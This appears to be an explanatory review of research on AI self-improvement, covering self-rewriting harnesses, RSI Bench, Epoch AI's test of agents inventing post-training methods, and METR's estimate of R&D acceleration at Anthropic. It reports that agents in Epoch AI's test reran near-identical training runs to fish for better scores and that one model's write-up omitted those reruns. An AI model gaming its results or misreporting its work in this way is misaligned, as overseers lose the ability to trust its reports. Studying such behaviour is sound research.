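Almost all these results are average accuracies, which can't show whether training amplified existing capabilities or created new ones. Xia and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each AMC and AIME competition problem but reported only the average accuracy (mean@32). They could have used the same samples to calculate pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, before and after training. The main results of Huang and colleagues and of Acikgoz and colleagues are also average accuracies. Bailey and colleagues use pass@4 for the larger model in their comparison, which doesn't measure what their own starting model could have reached with more attempts.

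The evidence on transfer is better. R-Zero and Agent0 trained on mathematics and improved on general reasoning tests, and Tool-R0 improved on benchmarks it had not trained on. These gains rule out simple memorisation of the training tasks, but they could still come from using existing skills more reliably. Transfer can also decline while the main score rises, as in *SQL-Zero*. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which pass@1 improved while answers became less varied and performance on unfamiliar problems fell.

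### The Self-Taught Optimizer

An agent can also improve the program that calls the model, leaving the weights alone. The best-known early example comes from Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. Their starting program, the improver, takes a piece of code and a scoring function, asks a language model for better versions and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is itself a piece of code, it can work on itself:

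Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Here Iₜ is the improver after round t, L is the language model, and û scores an improver by how well it improves solutions to sample tasks.

The main task was a noisy version of the parity problem discussed earlier, in which a program has to predict labels for ten-bit strings from examples, some of them mislabeled. The average score on new instances rose over the first few rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4, but fell with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, a weaker open model. Only 3 of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained at least 3%.

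GPT-3.5 started with a higher score than GPT-4 (65% versus 61%), so the starting score was again a poor guide to which model would benefit. GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable strategies, such as genetic algorithms, but implemented them badly. Some of its edits did little harm to a short solution but damaged the improver's own code. In other runs, it produced an improver that returned its input code unchanged, which ended further progress. Rewriting a working program seems harder for a model than writing a skill file, which even the smallest model in Lin and colleagues' study did well.

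GPT-4's improvements also transferred. Zelikman and colleagues tested one of its better improvers, from the fourth round, on five new tasks. It beat the original improver on all five, by between 1.5 points on an assignment problem and 54 points on a logic problem called 3-SAT (21.2% to 75.1%). They chose a successful improver, so a typical run might transfer less well. GPT-4 itself had not changed, but its improvers used better search strategies, such as keeping several promising solutions instead of one. They may mainly have made better use of what GPT-4 could already write.

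### Small models that rewrite their prompts

Small models have improved since 2023, and some can now make modest progress with this kind of loop. *From Frontier to Frugal*, an Amazon study by Akbar, Qu and colleagues, tested two existing methods. Gödel Agent lets a model rewrite its own running code, while GEPA rewrites only the prompt, keeping versions that work best on different examples.

With Gödel Agent, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 77.1% to 79.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and from 75.3% to 76.6% on MGSM, a set of maths word problems in ten languages. The agent's rewritten code extracted answers more flexibly from the model's replies, so some of these small gains may reflect fewer formatting failures. Akbar and colleagues also had to instruct the agent never to conclude that no improvement was needed, to keep small models from stopping early.

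The headline result is a 15.5% improvement for Claude Haiku 3 on MGSM using GEPA. This is a relative gain from a single run, although the paper describes it in one place as absolute. Three separate runs raised the score from 67% to 78.0%, 70.5% and 75.75%, gains of 3.5 to 11 percentage points. The mean score was 74.75%, a gain of 7.75 points, or about 12% in relative terms.

The original prompt had 13 words, and the evolved prompts averaged 467. The evolved prompts included instructions for handling questions in other languages and checking arithmetic. A person might have achieved much of the same gain by writing a better prompt, though the automatic search cost only four cents. Akbar and colleagues did not measure pass@k or test whether a prompt evolved for one benchmark helped on another.

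Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model, rose only from 93% to 94.2% on MGSM, which Akbar and colleagues attribute to a ceiling effect. The new prompt eliminated about 17% of Haiku 4.5's errors, compared with an average of 23% for Haiku 3, so the contrast between the models is smaller when measured by errors removed.

Gödel Agent originally reported much larger gains, such as a rise from 28% to 64% on MGSM. But in that experiment, GPT-4o rewrote a program that ran on the weaker GPT-3.5, which is closer to distillation, whereas Qwen3-4B had to both rewrite the program and run it.

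### A strong starting model

*AgentEvolver* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a much stronger model and lets it revise almost everything around its fixed weights, including tools, skills, workflows and memory. Each revision gets a version number, and the agent must test it before recording a decision to keep it. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software repair tasks, the system, configured to use Claude Opus 5, solved 578 of 731 tasks (79.1%) without the self-revision features and 600 (82.1%) with them.

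The totals are not enough to determine whether the extra 22 tasks are more than luck. A difference of at least 22 would be unlikely to occur by chance if self-revision solved 40 new tasks and lost 18 (p below 0.01), but would occur about one time in ten if it solved 100 and lost 78. Zhang and colleagues could not test this because they did not have the results for individual tasks. They also lacked full cost records, and the same computation spent on extra attempts might have solved as many tasks.

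Six case studies give more detail on what the agent changed, and two of them show that a better tool doesn't guarantee success at the task that prompted it. In one, the agent rewrote a tool for measuring image brightness in a game, cutting the typical running time from 1.35 to 0.94 seconds with the same results, but the game remained unfinished. In the other, it built a system for researching investment strategies and produced 40 versions, but the one it selected did not outperform the comparison.

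The agent reused some of its new tools later in the same projects, but Zhang and colleagues leave open whether they help with unrelated tasks. They propose freezing the collection of tools and comparing the agent with an unmodified one on new tasks, giving both the same budget. This would test whether the agent had accumulated useful capabilities and whether the tools saved more resources than it took to develop them.

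## Frontier systems: new discoveries and AI-assisted model development

AI has now proved results that no human had. On November 20, 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, published that month in the newsletter Understanding AI. The proof is code for the proof checker Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day.

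Because the proof was new, Claude can't have seen it in pretraining, which is always a possible explanation for success on older benchmarks. But the proof doesn't show whether training created the ability to find it or the base model already had it. To settle that, someone would have to give the base model the same tools, computation and human guidance (Alpöge says there was a good deal of guidance) and compare its pass@k with the trained model's. No one has published such a test.

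It would also be hard to decide what counts as an attempt. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein checked a shorter, 76,000-line version of the proof. As a crude illustration, suppose the trained model gets each line right 99.99% of the time and the base model 99.9%. If each had to write the whole proof in one go, the trained model would succeed about once in 2,000 attempts and the base model about once in 10³³, so training would appear to have created a new capability at any feasible k. But if Lean checks each line and the model can retry, the base model needs only about 0.1% more attempts per line. The real gap would be larger, because Lean can't confirm that a correct line helps complete the proof.

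### Improving a model and building its successor

The loops in the earlier sections mostly started from one base model and changed its weights or harness. Frontier companies also use their models to help build new ones. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, agents at these companies write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments, while people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained Luna, a smaller model, working from a fairly vague prompt.

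Luna's pretraining was already finished, so the usual questions about coverage still applied to it. A new base model is different because an agent can help with pretraining without solving the problems that the new model will solve. For example, it might find a fault that was corrupting a tenth of the mathematical text in the training data, or speed up the training code so that the same computers process 20% more text. The new model could then solve problems that the old one would fail in any practical number of attempts.

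The limits in this case come from data, computing power and the old model's skill at research. Some of the old model's limits may return if developers fill the new training set with its writing. It is also less clear what the "self" in self-improvement is, a question Salvaggio (2026) raises in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. At present the best answer is probably a company, including its researchers, data centres and models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its successor fully autonomously, and says Anthropic hasn't reached that point.

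### Agents doing AI research alone

RSI Bench tests whether agents can make this kind of improvement without help. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, describe 45 tasks that about 60 AI researchers wrote for Scale, an AI data company. Each task gives the agent a working baseline and up to 12 hours of time on an H100, a processor widely used for AI. The score is the share of the gap to perfection that the agent closes on a hidden test:

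score = (result − baseline) / (best possible result − baseline)

On one task, the baseline solves 11% of problems, so an agent that reaches 74% scores 63/89, or 71%. Results below the baseline receive negative scores.

Yi and Gosai tested 13 models, with three attempts at each task. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average, 29.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 27.4%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on the pretraining tasks. The agents made more progress on post-training and infrastructure, but often stopped early, tested the wrong ideas or looked for shortcuts.

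The low pretraining scores may partly reflect how they are calculated. On tasks that measure loss, a full score would require zero loss, which no model can reach because text is never fully predictable. Cutting the loss from 3.00 to 2.85 would score only 5%, though it could be a valuable discovery. Scores for human experts given the same 12 hours would be a much better comparison. The average over three attempts also understates what a company could get by running an agent many times and keeping the best result. Scores are also rising quickly. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 24.9%.

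The research group Epoch AI compared agents with human researchers more directly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a post-training method, then compared the results with the self-distillation method of Hübotter and colleagues, which neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. It seems to have copied techniques that Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method achieved 2% according to Epoch AI's longer report on the test, while Owen and Bye say that it failed to improve performance.

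Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5's working described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol's write-up omitted them. A loop that relied on these write-ups would have kept changes that had no effect, much as the memory loops kept revisions whose gains were mostly noise.

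Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the human paper but still fell short of its result. Astra came closest, with a method based on a partial reconstruction of the original. Fable 5.1 started to implement the original method but stopped after several failed experiments. These models could apparently recall a good research idea without being able to make it work, so a shortage of ideas was not the only problem. However, the test covers only one human method, and a different one might have been easier or harder to match.

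### Faster-falling pretraining loss

Pretraining progress has nonetheless sped up, at least at OpenAI. In November 2026, the company published the log-perplexity of 13 base models on a fixed sample of its own code. Log-perplexity is another name for cross-entropy loss, and lower values mean better predictions. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

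These small reductions add up over many tokens. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a fall of 0.156 multiplies the typical probability of a 100-token passage by e^15.6, or about six million. A fall of 0.022 multiplies it by about nine. A new base model can therefore make some solutions far more likely before any reinforcement learning. But much of the increase will concern wording and variable names rather than correctness. *The Coverage Principle* also showed that coverage can get worse while a measure close to cross-entropy improves.

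A curve of loss over time can't show how much of the improvement is due to AI. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI's recent gains may have come from applying a backlog of mostly human research and then using computing power that the company had not yet been able to exploit. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but the explanation fits the timing well, and it would mean that the recent rate of improvement partly reflects catching up.

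In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining scores despite being almost three years apart, and infers that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. If so, post-training can add a great deal to a base model of roughly constant quality. But two models with similar loss on a small sample of code may differ a lot in mathematics, and a change in how the models split text into tokens may have distorted the comparison.

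Even a perfect comparison of loss wouldn't show whether post-training amplified or created the abilities. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), leans towards amplification. He writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that methods other than pretraining are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining. Writing for Anthropic, Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Neither company has published the base models' pass@k, which would be much better evidence than loss.

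Lower loss doesn't translate directly into higher capability, either. OpenAI's loss data break with their earlier trend, but two broader capability indices do not. To explain this gap, METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

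### How much AI has sped up Anthropic

METR has also tried to measure AI's contribution from inside a company. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

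The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. METR estimates it has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also reports METR's figures for other methods of analysis, which range from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. This lower figure may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

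METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. On a simple reading, if progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI's help, progress would be about 1.18 times the old rate, so AI multiplies it by 1.6. With the 1.4 estimate, AI multiplies progress by only 1.3. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the initial acceleration in late 2025, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation.

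Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including its reasons for attributing so much of the acceleration to AI. Salvaggio objects that benchmarks with checkable answers favour the skills RLVR trains, so a rising index doesn't necessarily mean that models are getting better at choosing what to research.

The failures on RSI Bench and in Epoch AI's test are compatible with METR's estimate, because an AI that would fail as an independent researcher could still save a good researcher a lot of time. In those tests, agents had to complete a project alone. At Anthropic, researchers can choose the direction, discard bad results and leave the coding and routine experiments to agents. They also have access to unreleased models.

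### Diminishing returns

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that models are speeding up research but doubts that the effect will keep growing. He gives three reasons in *Lossy self-improvement*. Agents are good at optimising a single measure, such as test loss, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. Adding more agents helps less and less, because similar models propose similar solutions and people have to direct the agents. People will also still decide which expensive experiments get computing power.

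Lambert illustrates the second reason with Amdahl's law, a rule about parallel computing. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, the total speed-up is about 3.6 times. Even if that 80% took no time, the total speed-up would be only 5 times. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) expects designing and testing experiments to become ten times as fast in the near future, but not forming hypotheses or building intuition. Lambert also warns against mistaking the results of running thousands of agents for self-improvement. Running more agents is closer to raising k in pass@k than to creating a better model.

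The strongest reply comes from a calculation that already allows for diminishing returns. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes METR's doubling as given and asks how much faster researchers must be working. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic assessment.) Progress also comes from greater computing power, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, making labour alone L times as fast makes discovery √L times as fast, so labour must be 4 to 9 times as fast. New ideas also get harder to find, which raises Cotra's estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

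If Cotra is right, diminishing returns have not prevented a very large speed-up, and better models could increase it further. But this conclusion depends heavily on METR's estimate. If progress is 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast, labour in the same model needs to be only about 3 times as fast, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find, which is within the 3.6 from the Amdahl example. A tenfold speed-up, by contrast, is possible only if the work that AI can't accelerate used to take less than a tenth of researchers' time. The disagreement between Lambert and Cotra is therefore largely about how much of a researcher's job is judgment that AI can't yet speed up.

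Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted that analysis as well. A reader commenting on Interconnects asks whether the friction is permanent or "just today's bottleneck". Lambert's first reason looks the most likely to weaken, because a company can turn more of its research into tasks that are easy to check reliably. Someone would still have to choose which of those tasks are worth doing, and the agents in Epoch AI's test did that badly even with thousands of GPU-hours available.
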